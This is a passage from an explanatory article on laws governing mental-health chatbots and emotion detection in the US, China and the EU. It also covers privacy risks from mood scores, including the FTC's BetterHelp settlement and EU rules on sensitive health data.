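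Many newer laws copy California's. They usually require referrals to crisis services and forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and some require annual safety reports. Their long lists of exceptions may exempt some mainstream chatbots, and no technical agency decides what counts as a reasonable effort. Few of these laws require evidence that users get better or that a crisis flag identifies most people in danger.

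Illinois enacted a stricter law in August 2025. It bars companies from offering AI as therapy unless a licensed professional provides the treatment. Professionals may use AI for office tasks but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or detect clients' emotions or mental states. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it may not cover an AI journal sold for reflection.

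### Rules on detecting emotions in China and the EU

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user clearly stated an intention to attempt suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Chinese regulators often revise drafts before adopting them, so the final duties may differ.

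A bill in the Virginia Senate would similarly require large chatbot operators to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk. Companies would need a reliable way to do this, and neither sentiment scores nor frequency of use provides one.

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. This definition excludes ordinary text. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned uses of AI, the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education covers inferring emotions from how someone types, but not sentiment analysis of what they write.

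The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover an app that detects a shaking voice but not one that scores the words of a diary entry. Mind Companion would probably count as text analysis because it turns speech into text before scoring it. The rules depend on the kind of data rather than the possible harm, even though a written diary can reveal more than a tone of voice. Other EU rules still apply, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

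### Who may use a diary entry or a mood score

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA mainly applies to health-care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. Diel and colleagues point out that it doesn't automatically cover a chatbot, even one sold for mental health support. Users of wellbeing apps may therefore lack the medical confidentiality they often assume they have.

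The Federal Trade Commission's case against BetterHelp, an online therapy service, shows how even a small piece of information can expose someone. BetterHelp asked new customers about their mental health and promised to keep the answers private. In a complaint announced in March 2023, the commission alleged that the company shared email addresses and some questionnaire information with Facebook and other firms for advertising, and that in one instance it uploaded the email addresses of nearly two million current and former customers to Facebook.

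BetterHelp settled with the Federal Trade Commission without admitting wrongdoing and described its practices as standard for the industry. It agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health information for advertising. No court ruled on the allegations, but the case showed that the commission will act against a mental health company for breaking privacy promises even when HIPAA doesn't apply.

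Facebook could infer from an email address on a list of therapy customers that its owner had probably looked for help. That made the address sensitive, even though the commission did not accuse BetterHelp of selling transcripts of therapy sessions. An inferred mood could be more revealing. A company would have to read or process a long diary entry to learn much from it, but it can immediately sort a label such as "sadness: high", combine it with other data and use it to choose advertisements. The label may also be wrong, and the user may never see it.

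The EU's data protection law has stricter rules for health data, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal such information only indirectly. A series of mood scores that suggests depression would therefore probably count as sensitive, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis.

An app can reduce the risk by scoring entries on the user's phone, deleting scores it no longer needs and letting users turn the analysis off. Requiring companies to detect dependence makes this harder, because they have to keep weeks of personal data to notice that someone's use is changing.
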